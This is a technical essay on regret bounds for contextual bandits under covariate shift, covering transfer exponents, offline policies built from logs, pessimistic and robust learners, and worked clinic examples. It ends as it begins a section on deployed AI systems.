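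For source data, the transfer exponent bounds the average of 1/P(cell) by r^(−(d+γ)). When the two kinds of cell are divided optimally, the expected regret in a round after the shift is of order (r*)^(1+α). Summing this regret over the rounds gives the regret bound.

Because of the last step, the ideal cells are wider for choosing a drug than for estimating the drugs' effects. For α = 1, d = 1 and 8,000 patients from a single distribution, the ideal side for choosing is 8,000^(−1/4), or about 0.11, while the side that minimizes the average squared error of the estimates is still 0.05. Choosing requires wider cells because an unreliable estimate in a sparse region can lead to the wrong drug, even if such regions add little to the average error.

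### What the constants imply

For two arms and δ = 10^−6, the quantity 8K·log(K/δ) is about 232, so a cell of side r needs about 232/r² visits. The table uses λ = 1, the smallest value the algorithm allows.

| Side of cell | Visits needed | Lead needed to discard an arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 233 | 8 |
| 1/2 | 929 | 4 |
| 1/4 | 3,715 | 2 |
| 1/8 | 14,857 | 1 |
| 1/16 | 59,428 | 0.5 |
| 1/32 | 237,710 | 0.25 |

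Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no arm can trail the best arm by more than 1. The algorithm therefore can't discard any arm until it reaches cells of side 1/16, which takes about 59,000 visits to a single cell. Even at that size, the guarantee that a surviving arm trails the best by at most 16λr adds nothing, because 16/16 = 1. The bound first becomes informative at side 1/32, after about 238,000 visits.

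The clinic would do even worse, because its two drugs never differ by more than 0.3. It would need cells of side 1/32, and even then only the youngest and oldest patients have a difference above 0.25. If ages are evenly spread, those cells fill up after about 7.6 million patients, or about 2,000 years at ten a day. Until then the algorithm would choose between the drugs with equal probability for every patient, with a per-round regret of 0.075. A longer run also requires a smaller δ, which raises the requirement further, but only logarithmically.

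These numbers come from worst-case inequalities and don't predict how a sensibly tuned version would perform. The theory is about rates. Halving the side of a cell takes four times as many visits whether the multiplier is 232 or 1, and the exponents in the regret bound are the same either way. An operator could choose much smaller constants, like those in the example of the two patients, but the proof would no longer guarantee that the algorithm keeps the best drug as a candidate.

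## The regret bound and the degradation it predicts

The main theorem of Suk and Kpotufe bounds the expected regret of Algorithm 1 over the n_Q rounds after a shift. With n for the total number of rounds and L for K·log(K/δ), the bound is

C·n_Q·[ min{ (L/n_P)^((1+α)/(2+α+d+γ)), (L/n_Q)^((1+α)/(2+α+d)) } + L/n_Q + nδ ],

where the constant C does not depend on n_P or n_Q. Inside the minimum, the expression with n_P is the per-round regret that source experience alone would allow, and the expression with n_Q is what target experience alone would allow. The algorithm does about as well as the better of the two without knowing which it is. The other terms matter little: L/n_Q accounts for a limited number of start-up rounds, and nδ covers the small chance that the estimates are misleading. With δ = 1/n², that chance adds at most a constant to the total regret.

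### Effective past experience

Leaving out L and the constants, Suk and Kpotufe rewrite the per-round regret as

(N + n_Q)^(−(1+α)/(2+α+d)), where N = n_P^((2+α+d)/(2+α+d+γ)).

N, the effective past experience, is the number of target rounds equivalent to the n_P source rounds. Replacing the minimum with the sum changes the result by at most a constant factor, because the larger of N and n_Q is at least half their sum.

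If γ = 0, then N = n_P and each old round is worth as much as a new one, up to a constant. As γ grows, N falls towards 1 and the old rounds improve only the constants in the bound. In the clinic example, the original patients became scarcer towards age 90, while the new population is spread evenly over all ages. Here d = 1, α = 1 and γ = 2, so the clinic's 8,000 old records are worth about 8,000^(4/6) = 400 patients from the new population.

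As in the case without a shift, the rate improves if the target contexts cover their range almost evenly. α then drops out of the formula for N. For the clinic, N becomes 8,000^(3/5), or about 220. The old records now count for fewer new patients because each new patient is worth more.

Related problems have the same structure. *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Contextual Dynamic Pricing* (2025) concerns a seller who sets a price in each context. The old data count as (κ·n_P)^((d+3)/(d+3+γ)) new rounds, where κ measures how thoroughly the old data cover combinations of context and price. A lower bound matches the regret up to a logarithmic factor. Cai, Cai and Li also prove a sharper rate for bandits that start from logged source data.

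### A jump, a plateau and a recovery

The bound implies a particular curve for per-round regret over time. Let τ be the number of rounds since the shift, and suppose for simplicity that the source and target contexts have the same dimension and margin exponent.

1. Just before the shift, per-round regret has fallen to about n_P^(−(1+α)/(2+α+d)).
2. In the first rounds after it, the algorithm has only source experience, and regret is about n_P^(−(1+α)/(2+α+d+γ)). The extra γ makes the exponent smaller, so regret jumps.
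3. While τ is well below N, the new rounds hardly change N + τ, and regret stays on a plateau.
4. Once τ is well above N, regret falls like τ^(−(1+α)/(2+α+d)), as it would for a system with no past.
5. When τ reaches n_P, regret is back at its level before the shift.

The table gives the per-round regret, (N + τ)^(−0.4), for a million source rounds, α = 1 and d = 2, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

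| Rounds since the shift | γ = 0, N = 1,000,000 | γ = 2, N ≈ 19,300 | γ = 5, N = 1,000 | γ = ∞, no useful past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.063 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.061 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.063 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

A more severe shift produces a higher plateau that ends sooner. Full recovery, meaning a return to regret of 0.004, takes about a million target rounds for any positive γ, because the last part of the recovery depends almost entirely on new experience.

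Past experience therefore reduces regret mainly in the early rounds. Over the first thousand rounds after the shift, total regret is about 54 with γ = 5 and 105 with no useful past experience. Over the first million, it is about 6,500 and 6,600, respectively. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Locally Private Nonparametric Contextual Multi-armed Bandits with Transfer Learning*, also observe that transfer helps mainly early on, when a new policy would otherwise incur high regret. Learning is slower in their setting because users randomize their data for privacy before the server receives it. With evenly spread contexts, d = 2, α = 1 and a privacy parameter of 1, per-round regret after a million rounds is about 0.01, compared with 0.001 without privacy.

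The relative size of the jump in regret grows with past experience. With γ = 5, a system with 10,000 source rounds goes from 0.025 to 0.16, a factor of about 6. With 100 million source rounds, it goes from 0.0006 to 0.025, a factor of 40. Operators of the more experienced system would therefore see a larger relative deterioration, even though its regret is lower both before and after the shift.

Suk and Kpotufe count regret only after the shift because a bound on total regret could hide the jump. At the rate in the table, a million source rounds already allow a total regret of order 4,000. If the system then incurred the maximum regret of 1 in each of the next thousand rounds, the total would rise by only about a quarter.

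A density ratio of 50, as in the nursing-home contract, has γ = 0 but makes the million source rounds worth only about 20,000 target rounds. Regret then starts at 0.019, the same as for γ = 2. As n_P grows, the jump stays at a factor of about 5 for the density ratio of 50, but for γ = 2 it reaches 8 at 100 million source rounds. For two arms and two million rounds in total, the logarithmic factor K·log(Kn) is about 30, which raises the starting values from 0.004, 0.019 and 0.063 to 0.016, 0.051 and 0.12.

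### Twenty dimensions

If d is 20 instead of 2 and α is still 1, the exponent drops from 0.4 to 2/23, or about 0.087. A million source rounds bring per-round regret down only to 0.30, even without a shift. After a shift, it is 0.33 for γ = 2 and 0.37 for γ = 5.

In twenty dimensions with γ = 5, the million rounds before the shift are worth about 85,000 target rounds, compared with 1,000 in two dimensions, because adding 5 to 23 changes the exponent less than adding 5 to 5. But 85,000 rounds are of little use in twenty dimensions, where halving the regret takes about 2,900 times as many rounds and reaching a regret of 0.004 would take about 4 × 10^27 rounds.

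The curve is almost flat in this case because the system never learned much. If a real system with many features chooses well, either its contexts occupy a set of much lower dimension or the problem has some structure beyond smoothness, such as a wide margin. Suk and Kpotufe point out that the exponent reaches 1/2 once α is at least d. With α = d = 20, a million source rounds would give a per-round regret of 0.001 without a shift and 0.002 after a shift with γ = 5. But this requires an extreme margin. If the constant in the margin condition is 1, the best arm's lead can be below 0.5 for only about one context in a million.

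### The lower bound

An upper bound alone doesn't show whether a better algorithm could avoid the jump. Suk and Kpotufe answer this question by treating classification as a bandit problem. Each context has a label, 0 or 1, and the bandit has one arm for each label. The reward is 1 if the chosen arm matches the label and 0 otherwise. Choosing an arm is then the same as guessing a label, and because one arm's reward reveals the other's, seeing only the chosen arm's reward loses no information. Expected regret equals the expected number of mistakes beyond those of the best possible classifier.

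If a bandit algorithm had very low regret on all such problems, its choices would yield a classifier with very low excess error. But Kpotufe and Martinet proved that no classifier can guarantee an excess error below the order of (N + n_Q)^(−(1+α)/(2+α+d)). Therefore no bandit algorithm can guarantee per-round regret of a lower order.

Suk and Kpotufe state the bandit result only for two arms and α below d. The result also relies on a 2004 theorem of Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile to turn the bandit into a classifier, which adds an error of order √(log n_Q / n_Q). It applies only where this error is smaller than the bound, roughly where n_P is at most n_Q^((2+α+d+γ)/(2+2α)). For α = 1, d = 2, γ = 0 and a million source rounds, this condition excludes about the first 63,000 target rounds.

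A simpler conversion removes this restriction on sample sizes. It picks one of the n_Q target rounds at random and uses the decision rule from that round as the classifier. The classifier's expected excess error equals the expected per-round regret, so the conversion adds no error.

The upper and lower bounds still differ because only the upper bound depends on K, the number of arms. Ma and colleagues find the same mismatch in their own bounds and call closing it a challenging open problem.

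The bound is tight, meaning that it has a matching lower bound: for every algorithm, some problem that satisfies the assumptions forces regret of this order. A particular shift with γ = 5 may cause less regret. For the clinic with thinning ages, the formula predicts a jump from about 0.011 to 0.05, but the real jump could be much smaller because drug B is so clearly better for the oldest patients. In the hard problems used to prove the lower bound, the best actions are nearly tied exactly where source contexts are rare.

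### Several past shifts

Most systems go through more than one change. Suppose the past consists of several phases, where phase j has n_j rounds and a transfer exponent γ_j relative to the current contexts. Suk and Kpotufe prove the same bound with γ replaced by the average exponent

γ̄ = sum over phases of (n_j/n_P)·γ_j.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of phases or their order. This differs from much of the work on non-stationary bandits, where regret grows with the number of changes or their total size.

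However, the average can be misleading when the phases differ. Suppose half of a million past rounds have γ = 0 and the other half have γ = 10. The average is 5, which for α = 1 and d = 2 gives 1,000 effective rounds and an initial regret of 0.063. But the half with γ = 0 alone provides about 500,000 effective rounds, enough for an initial regret of 0.005.

The loss comes from one step in the proof, which uses Jensen's inequality to replace the average of r^γ_j over the phases with the smaller quantity r^γ̄. The number of old contexts in a cell of side r depends on that average. For example, if r = 0.1 and two equally long phases have γ = 0 and γ = 10, the average is about 0.5, while r^γ̄ is 0.00001. If even one short phase has γ = ∞, then γ̄ is infinite and the bound is no better than it would be without any past data.

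Algorithm 1 itself never computes an average exponent. It counts similar contexts, and contexts from an unhelpful phase can't lower the count. The effective past experience is therefore at least that of the most useful single phase:

N ≥ max over j of n_j^((2+α+d)/(2+α+d+γ_j)), up to constants.

For example, a clinic that treats tourists every summer can start each summer with the data from all its earlier summers, even if its winter patients are very different. Galbraith and Kpotufe face the same problem with classification trees trained on several sources, and write that it is unclear whether bounds based on an average exponent are "tight in any meaningful sense".

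### Simulations

Suk and Kpotufe also ran Algorithm 1 on artificial problems with two features and three arms. Target contexts were uniform on a square, while the source density was proportional to the distance from one corner, raised to the power γ. Each arm's reward function had 25 cone-shaped bumps that pointed up or down at random. They raised or lowered each arm's reward outside the bumps by a random amount of up to 0.3, so that one arm was best there. The observed rewards included Gaussian noise.

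Total regret after the shift, averaged over 20 runs for each setting, fell as the number of source rounds grew with γ and n_Q held fixed, and rose with γ when the numbers of rounds were fixed. Both patterns appeared whether the bumps clustered around the middle of the square or spread over all of it.

They then compared Algorithm 1 with Slivkins's algorithm from *Contextual Bandits with Similarity Information*, which has to work even if an adversary chooses the contexts. Neither algorithm benefited from a small number of source rounds, but with enough of them, Algorithm 1 made better use of the past data. This fits the idea that protecting against an adversary makes an algorithm too cautious about using reliable past data.

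The experiments support the direction of each effect but test the curve only weakly. They show total regret for different values of n_P and γ rather than per-round regret over time, so they would not show a plateau. The source also thins out only towards a single corner, which is a fairly mild shift for a given γ. Every problem was built to satisfy the theorem's main assumptions, and none came from a deployed system.

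### When old and new data together beat either alone

In the bound, regret depends on whichever source of data is better, the old or the new, and having both improves only the constant. Recent work on regression shows that this is partly because the bound describes the worst case. The task there is to estimate a function, with squared error averaged over target contexts, and there are no arms to choose.

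Zhou and Yang (2025), in *On a synergistic learning phenomenon in nonparametric domain adaptation*, derive the exact rate for one family of shifts. The target is uniform on [0, 1], and the source density is a·x^(a−1), which becomes thin near 0 when a is above 1. For a ≥ 1, this family has γ = a − 1. For Lipschitz functions, the shift does not slow the rate if a is below 2.5. With a = 2 and a million source observations, the squared error is about 0.0001, the same as without a shift, while the worst-case formula with γ = 1 gives 0.001.

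When a is above 2.5, source and target data can help in different places. The table shows the squared error, omitting constants, for a = 4 and a million source observations.

| Target observations | Source data alone | Target data alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0022 | 0.0005 |
| 31,600 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0003 |
| 100,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
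| 1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The advantage is largest at about 31,600 target observations, where either dataset alone gives the same error and combining them cuts it by a factor of about 3. The source data are plentiful away from 0, and the target data cover the region near 0, where source data are scarce. Reaching the combined error with target data alone would take about 178,000 observations.

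The exact rate also predicts a different curve for this pair. Right after the shift, the worst-case formula for γ = 3 gives an error of 0.01, a hundred times the level before the shift, while the exact rate gives 0.001. Both errors stay flat for about 1,000 target observations. After that, the worst-case error falls like n_Q^(−2/3) and the exact error like n_Q^(−1/3), so the two curves meet at about a million observations.

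In Zhou and Yang's simulations with a = 4, rougher functions and 3,000 to 100,000 source observations, the advantage grew at close to the predicted rate. It also stayed bounded for target sample sizes outside the predicted window. But the predicted growth is slow. In some of their settings the exponent is 0.06, which means the advantage increases by only about 23% between 3,000 and 100,000 source observations.

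Xiang, Zhou and Yang (2026) explain in *Synergistic Learning in Domain Adaptation with a Known Link* that a bounded density ratio rules out this kind of gain. Neither dataset then covers any region far too thinly, so the larger one alone is about as good as both together. The paper also gives an exception outside covariate shift, where combining the data can improve the rate even when the context distributions are identical, if the target function is the running total of the source function.

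Zamolodtchikov extends the analysis to unbounded contexts, where transfer exponents are often infinite. His transfer function is the average of p(X)^(−u) over the target distribution, where p is the source density. It measures how much of the target falls where source contexts are rare. The index u_P is the supremum of the values of u for which this average is finite. Unlike γ, u_P is larger when transfer is easier. A second index, u_Q, uses the target's density instead of p, because a target with long tails is hard to learn even from its own data.

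For one feature and a Lipschitz function, the squared error from source data alone falls as n_P^(−u_P), or as n_P^(−2/3) if u_P is above 2/3. The same holds for target data, with n_Q and u_Q in place of n_P and u_P. Using both datasets improves the rate only if one of u_P and u_Q is above 2/3 and the other is below it, and n_Q lies between n_P and n_P^(u_P/u_Q). With d features, the threshold is 2/(2+d).

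Suppose the context is the time since a patient's symptoms began, and it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one week before the shift and three weeks after it. The density ratio grows without limit, so γ is infinite. The source data still helps, although it would appear worthless judged by γ alone. Since u_P is 1/3, a million source observations bring the squared error down to about 0.01. Adding 1,000 target observations, which would also give 0.01 on their own, reduces it to about 0.003. If the new mean were at most a week and a half, the shift would not slow the rate at which the error falls.

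The gain arises because the best dataset differs from place to place. Near a context x, the squared error is about (n_P·p(x) + n_Q·q(x))^(−2/3), where q is the target density, so each estimate can rely on whichever dataset is denser there. Zamolodtchikov's estimator averages the outcomes of nearby observations, and the number used from each dataset is set separately at every point. Using it requires knowing how smooth the function is, but not the two indices.

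His theory requires the density to stay roughly constant, in relative terms, within a distance of 1 from any context. This excludes Gaussians and the power-law sources that Zhou and Yang study. When applied to those power-law sources anyway, his formulas give the right combined rate but too wide a range of sample sizes.

These papers bound estimation error, not regret. Still, Algorithm 1 also uses the combined count of old and new contexts near each patient to choose its cells, so it may benefit in the same way. If it does, its regret during recovery would be lower than the minimum in Suk and Kpotufe's theorem suggests.

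## Policies trained on logged data and then frozen

Many deployed systems have no recovery phase, because they stop learning before they encounter the new contexts. Their developers train a policy on a log of past decisions and deploy it without further training. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making*, give the usual reasons for learning from logs: trying out actions on live cases can be unsafe, unethical or too costly, for example in healthcare or driving.

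A frozen policy's per-round regret stays at the plateau, so its total regret grows in proportion to use. The table compares the total regret of a system that keeps learning with that of a frozen one, again omitting constants and logarithmic factors. It continues the earlier example with a million source rounds, α = 1 and d = 2, for which Suk and Kpotufe's bound gives a frozen policy a per-round regret of n_P^(−2/(5+γ)).

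| Transfer exponent | Learning, 1 million rounds | Frozen, 1 million rounds | Learning, 10 million rounds | Frozen, 10 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 3,400 | 4,000 | 21,000 | 40,000 |
| γ = 2 | 6,100 | 19,000 | 26,000 | 190,000 |
| γ = 5 | 6,500 | 63,000 | 26,000 | 630,000 |

With γ = 0, freezing the policy adds little regret over the first million rounds, since a second million rounds of data would improve the policy only slightly. With γ = 5, freezing multiplies regret by about 10 over the first million rounds and by 24 over ten million.

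### How much a log is worth

Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm chooses its own actions before the shift, so it can keep trying every arm that might still be the best. A developer who works from a log has to accept whatever the earlier decision-makers tried. Cai and colleagues capture this with the exploration coefficient:

κ = K × (the lowest probability with which the log's policy played any arm, in any context that occurs under Q).

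κ is 1 if the logging policy picked arms uniformly at random, and 0 if it never tried some arm in some target context. If doctors in the clinic gave the less popular drug to 5% of patients at every age, then κ = 2 × 0.05 = 0.1.

Their theorem allows any Hölder exponent β up to 1 and assumes that target contexts cover their range evenly. That assumption removes α from the denominator of the exponent, so regret falls faster than in the table above. For a fixed number of arms, and αβ no larger than d, the minimax regret over n_Q target rounds is, up to a constant,

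n_Q·(n_Q + N)^(−β(1+α)/(d+2β)), where N = (κ·n_P)^((d+2β)/(d+2β+γ)).

The upper and lower bounds match without a logarithmic gap. The formula describes a system that starts with the log and then keeps learning. A frozen policy uses its first decision rule for ever, so setting n_Q = 1 gives its per-round regret:

(κ·n_P)^(−β(1+α)/(d+2β+γ)).

The next table applies both formulas to the clinic's 8,000 records, with d = 1, α = 1 and β = 1. γ = 2 is the case where patients become scarcer towards age 90.

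| Share who got the rarer drug | κ | N, γ = 0 | Frozen regret, γ = 0 | N, γ = 2 | Frozen regret, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 8,000 | 0.0025 | 220 | 0.027 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 800 | 0.012 | 55 | 0.069 |
| 0.5% | 0.01 | 80 | 0.054 | 14 | 0.17 |

If only 5% of the patients in a log received one of the drugs, the log loses nine-tenths of its value when γ = 0 and about three-quarters when γ = 2. Rougher rewards (a smaller β) reduce the value further. With β = 1/2, κ = 1 and γ = 2, the 8,000 records are only as useful as data from 89 new patients, and a policy trained on them and then frozen has a regret of about 0.11 per patient.

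When κ = 0, N = 0 however long the log is. Cai and colleagues explain this with a three-armed problem in which the log contains only plays of arm 3. Even an infinitely long log of this kind would not show which of the other two arms is better. A system that keeps learning can still find out by trying them, but any choice a frozen policy makes between them is a guess.

Like the transfer exponent, κ depends on the worst region of the covariate space. If the doctors never gave drug A to patients over 85, then κ = 0, even if the log is excellent for everyone younger. The formula also combines the rarest arm anywhere with the thinnest coverage anywhere, even if the two problems affect different patients. A log can therefore be much more useful than its N indicates.

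Cai and colleagues' algorithm uses the log in a way that would also suit a frozen policy. In each cell it pools old and new outcomes and sets a limit on further trials of each arm. With enough logged outcomes the limit is zero, and the algorithm discards the poor arms before the first new patient arrives. The basic version requires the values of β, γ and κ in advance.

### Choosing by a lower confidence bound

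Good doctors produce logs with a small κ, because if they know that drug B is better for elderly patients, they will rarely give those patients drug A. But a system that only has to choose well gains little from a precise estimate of a bad drug's effect.

Pessimism takes advantage of this. For each arm i, let f̂_i be its average logged reward near the current context, and b_i an allowance for error that is large enough to cover chance and bias. The rule plays the arm with the highest lower confidence bound, f̂_i − b_i. If j is the arm it plays and * is the best arm, then

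f_j ≥ f̂_j − b_j ≥ f̂_* − b_* ≥ f_* − 2b_*.

The regret is therefore at most 2b_*, which depends only on how often the best arm appears in the log. For a rule that plays the arm with the highest average, the same steps give a bound of b_* + b_j, which can be large because an arm with few trials may have the highest average by luck.

Suppose the log holds 400 patients aged about 83, of whom 396 got drug B and 4 got drug A. Drug B cured 58% of its patients, while drug A's true cure rate is 34%. There is a 12% chance that at least three of the four patients on drug A recovered, in which case a rule that picks the drug with the highest average chooses A. A system that kept learning would correct the mistake within a few dozen patients, but a frozen one keeps giving A to patients of that age, lowering each one's chance of a cure by 0.24. A pessimistic rule subtracts 1/√m from each drug's average,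 where m is the number of patients who got it, and picks the drug with the highest resulting lower bound. The bound for B is 0.58 − 0.05 = 0.53, and the bound for A can't exceed 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so this rule chooses B even if all four patients on A recovered.

The same caution makes the policy likely to keep using the worse drug when the doctors rarely tried the better one. If 396 of the patients had received drug A and only 4 drug B, the pessimistic rule would switch to B only if all four recovered, which has an 11% chance of happening. The highest-average rule would switch if at least two recovered, which has an 80% chance. If patients on drug B recovered at its true cure rate, the doctors would have had to try it on about 12 patients for the pessimistic rule to favour it.

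*Offline Contextual Bandits with Covariate Shift* (2025) studies nonparametric rewards under covariate shift, combining pessimism with transfer exponents. It establishes the minimax number of logged rounds needed to reach a given accuracy and shows that a pessimistic algorithm attains it.

A short calculation shows why pessimism can achieve the best rate. In the worst-covered place, a cell of side r holds about n_P·r^(d+γ) logged contexts, and the log played the best arm in at least a share κ/K of them. Ignoring constants and logarithms,

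b_* = 1/√(κ·n_P·r^(d+γ)) + r^β.

The two terms are equal at r = (κ·n_P)^(−1/(d+2β+γ)), which makes b_* of order (κ·n_P)^(−β/(d+2β+γ)). Regret arises only where the best arm leads by less than 2b_*, and the margin condition limits such contexts to a share of order b_*^α. Multiplying the size of the lead by this share gives order b_*^(1+α), which matches the frozen rate derived from Cai and colleagues' formula.

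The rule achieves this without γ or κ as inputs. Each cell size gives a valid lower bound, so the system can compute all the bounds and use the highest for each arm. It does require λ and β to calculate the allowance for bias. If the shift is mild, the relevant cells contain plenty of data and the allowances are small, so pessimism adds almost no regret.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) had already analysed the lower-confidence-bound rule for bandits without a shift in contexts. It measures a log by how far the policy that produced it departs from an expert's, and ignores how well the log covers other policies. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Learning Offline f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2026) finds that, with this single-policy coverage, fewer records are enough when the objective includes a reverse Kullback–Leibler penalty, which discourages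 large departures from a reference policy. The number of records needed for an error of ε then grows like 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² in earlier bounds under the same coverage. For an error of 0.01, that means on the order of 100 records instead of 10,000, though the error refers to the penalized objective.

### Policy transfer coefficients

Everything so far judges a log by the records near each context. Nguyen-Tang and Arora use a class F of candidate reward functions, such as all linear functions or all neural networks of a given size, and assume that the true function f* belongs to it. Let μ be the policy that produced the log and π a policy that the developer would like to match. The pair (ρ, C) is a policy transfer coefficient from μ to π if, for every f in F,

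|E_π[f* − f]|^(2ρ) ≤ C·E_μ[(f* − f)²].

The left-hand side measures the error in f's prediction of π's average reward, and the right-hand side measures how badly f fits the log. When the inequality holds, any candidate f that fits the log well also predicts π's average reward well, even if the log never contains π's actions.

If μ plays each action at least 1/b times as often as π does, the condition holds with ρ = 1 and C = b, because

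(E_π[f* − f])² ≤ E_π[(f* − f)²] ≤ b·E_μ[(f* − f)²].

The exponent ρ can also be finite when no such b exists. Nguyen-Tang and Arora give an example with a single context, in which each arm is a number a between −1 and 1. We can think of a as a dose, measured relative to the smallest one that works. The reward jumps from 0 to 1 at an unknown threshold, whose true value is a = 0, and π picks doses uniformly. Suppose the log's density just above 0 is proportional to a³. A candidate that places the threshold at a small t > 0 misjudges π's expected reward by an amount proportional to t, but its squared error on the log is only proportional to t⁴. The condition then requires ρ = 2.

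For ρ ≥ 1 and a large enough log of n records, the best worst-case error is of order

(C·d_F/n)^(1/(2ρ)),

apart from logarithmic factors and the number of arms. Here d_F is the pseudo-dimension, a standard measure of how complex the functions in F are. Halving the error takes 4 times as many records when ρ = 1 and 16 times as many when ρ = 2.

The algorithm that achieves this is also pessimistic. Among the candidates that fit the log nearly as well as the best one, it picks the one that assigns the current policy the lowest value. It then shifts the policy towards the arms to which that candidate assigns high values, and repeats. It doesn't require ρ or C as inputs, so it achieves the faster rate automatically when the transfer is easy.

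The drawback is the assumption that F contains the true function, because a class rich enough to contain it may have a very large pseudo-dimension. For standard neural networks with W weights and L layers, the pseudo-dimension can be of order W·L·log W, or about 10^8 for a million weights and ten layers. The bound is then uninformative until the log has well over a hundred million records.

Judging a policy can also be easier than learning the reward function. In the concentric spheres example, suppose the points on each sphere are actions and each policy picks uniformly from one sphere. A flat boundary through the centre divides every sphere in half, so all these policies have the same value, 1/2. The developer loses nothing by choosing any of them, and ρ can be arbitrarily close to 0. Hanneke and Kpotufe's exponent is 1 here, because finding the boundary still takes data.

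The contexts have the same distribution under μ and π throughout. The coefficient describes a change from the old decisions to the new ones, so the theorem doesn't cover the clinic's move into nursing homes.

### When a density ratio limits the shift

Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, allow the contexts to change, and their system is frozen most of the time. It works in epochs, and in the simplest schedule each epoch is as long as all the earlier ones combined. At the start of each epoch, the system fits a reward function to the previous epoch's data and uses it until the epoch ends. A million rounds require about 20 such updates, or about five if the developer knows the number of rounds in advance.

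They assume that the true reward function belongs to a known class F. The number A ≥ 1 is the largest density ratio between the context distribution in any round and a common base distribution. Over T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

√(A³·K·T·log(|F|/δ)),

where |F| is the number of functions in the class. Neither γ nor the number of features appears in the formula, although the functions may depend on all of them.

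If A is close to 1, the guarantee is nearly the same as for unchanging contexts. With A = 2, the bound is 2.8 times as large, and reaching a given per-round regret takes 8 times as many rounds. With A = 10, these factors are 32 and 1,000. This cubic growth may overstate the number of rounds needed. For a single shift in regression, Pathak and colleagues' effective sample size is n_P/b, so the number of samples needed to keep it constant grows only in proportion to the density ratio b.

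A bound that depends on the density ratio gives no guarantee when that ratio is infinite, as it is in the clinic with few patients near 90. The transfer exponent still gives a rate in that case.

### Preparing for the worst shift

In the third approach, the developer specifies in advance which shifts the policy should withstand. *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Luong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lets both contexts and rewards change. The developer defines how far apart any two contexts are, and likewise any two rewards. Two limits, ε_X and ε_Y, restrict how far the context and reward distributions can move. A policy's value is its expected reward under the worst combination of changes within these limits.

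The learner is pessimistic twice over. For each context and arm, it computes the worst average reward that ε_Y allows and then subtracts an allowance for sampling error. With rewards between 0 and 1, its shortfall from the best possible worst-case value is of order

C_rob·√(log(|X||A|/δ)/n),

where |X| and |A| are the numbers of contexts and arms, both finite. A matching lower bound shows that no learner can do better in general. The coefficient is

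C_rob = max over allowed P′ of Σ_x P′(x)/√P(x) · Σ_a π*(a|x)/√μ(a|x),

with π* the best robust policy and μ the log's policy.

Suppose the clinic has only two contexts, patients under 76 and patients over 76, who make up 98% and 2% of the log, and that each drug went to half of each group. C_rob is 1.6 without any shift. It rises to 2.5 if the budget allows 10% of patients to move from one group to the other, and to 10 if the budget allows all patients to be over 76. In that last case, the same accuracy requires 39 times as many records as it does without shift.

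Earlier guarantees for separate context and reward shifts required the log to include every arm in every context, but Luong and colleagues require it to include only the best robust arm in each context. However, if ε_X is positive, the log must contain every possible context, because the worst-case shift can always move a few patients into a context missing from the log.

When the policy may choose any arm in any context, the context-shift budget ε_X does not affect the learner's choice, because the best arm for an 83-year-old is the same however many 83-year-olds arrive. A larger budget does weaken the guarantee. The budget affects the choice only when a restriction links the choices in different contexts, such as a limit on how many patients can get an expensive drug.

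A policy chosen to be robust to reward shift can lose reward if the rewards never change. Suppose one arm always gives 0.52, another gives 1 or 0 with equal probability, and a shift can change each arm's rewards by an expected squared amount of at most 0.04. The worst case lowers the first arm's mean by 0.2, to 0.32, but the second's by only about 0.14, to 0.36, because a reward of 0 can't fall further. The robust policy therefore plays the second arm and loses an average of 0.02 in each round without a shift. This can't happen in the clinic, where every outcome is 0 or 1. If change is measured the same way for both drugs and has the same limit, the worst case may produce a tie between them but never reverses their order.

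*Offline Contextual Bandits with Covariate Shift* criticizes robust methods in general as "overly conservative" when the environment changes in a more structured way. Covariate shift is one such change, and a developer who knows that rewards are stable does not need a reward budget.

Luong and colleagues tested their learner on a trial that randomized 19,435 stroke patients to combinations of aspirin and heparin. They used four groups by age and consciousness as the contexts and counted a patient as a success if alive and independent after six months. They trained on most countries and tested on four others, with a limit on heparin use so that the context budget would matter. The robust policy had an estimated success rate of 43.4%, compared with 36.3% for the same learner with both budgets set to zero.

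The gain was 7 percentage points, with a 90% interval from about 1 to 11. That interval reflects variation between hospitals within the four test countries, so it gives little information about how the policy would do in a fifth. Still, the result suggests that protecting against shift need not reduce performance in practice when the shift is modest. The four countries' patient mixes differed from the training mix by 0.03 to 0.19 in total variation.

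### A live trial before freezing

A developer who can run a short live trial can avoid much of the damage from a poor log. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's hybrid algorithm has n logged records and m live rounds. It uses half of the live rounds to train a new policy from scratch and the other half to choose between that policy and the one trained on the log. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of arms, the final policy's error is at most

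1/√m + min{ (C·d_F/n)^(1/(2ρ)), √(d_F/m) }.

For a million records, 10,000 live rounds, d_F = 100 and C = 1, the error guarantee from the log alone is 0.01 if ρ = 1 and 0.32 if ρ = 4. With the trial, these become 0.02 and 0.11. The trial raises the guaranteed error by about 0.01 when the log was already good (ρ = 1) and cuts it by about two-thirds when the log was poor (ρ = 4).

The lower bound contains the same minimum, so in the worst case mixing the two kinds of data does no better than using the better kind alone. The theorem assumes that logged and live contexts come from the same distribution, but the step that chooses between the two finished policies does not depend on where the log came from. That step also works after a covariate shift, provided that the trial draws its patients from the population that the frozen policy will serve.

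## Do deployed AI systems degrade as the bound predicts?

The clinic, with its one feature and two drugs, fits Suk and Kpotufe's assumptions almost perfectly. Deployed AI systems fit them less well. A recommender comes fairly close, as does a router that sends each query to one of several language models. A general-purpose agent, which uses software tools to carry out written instructions, fits them much less closely.

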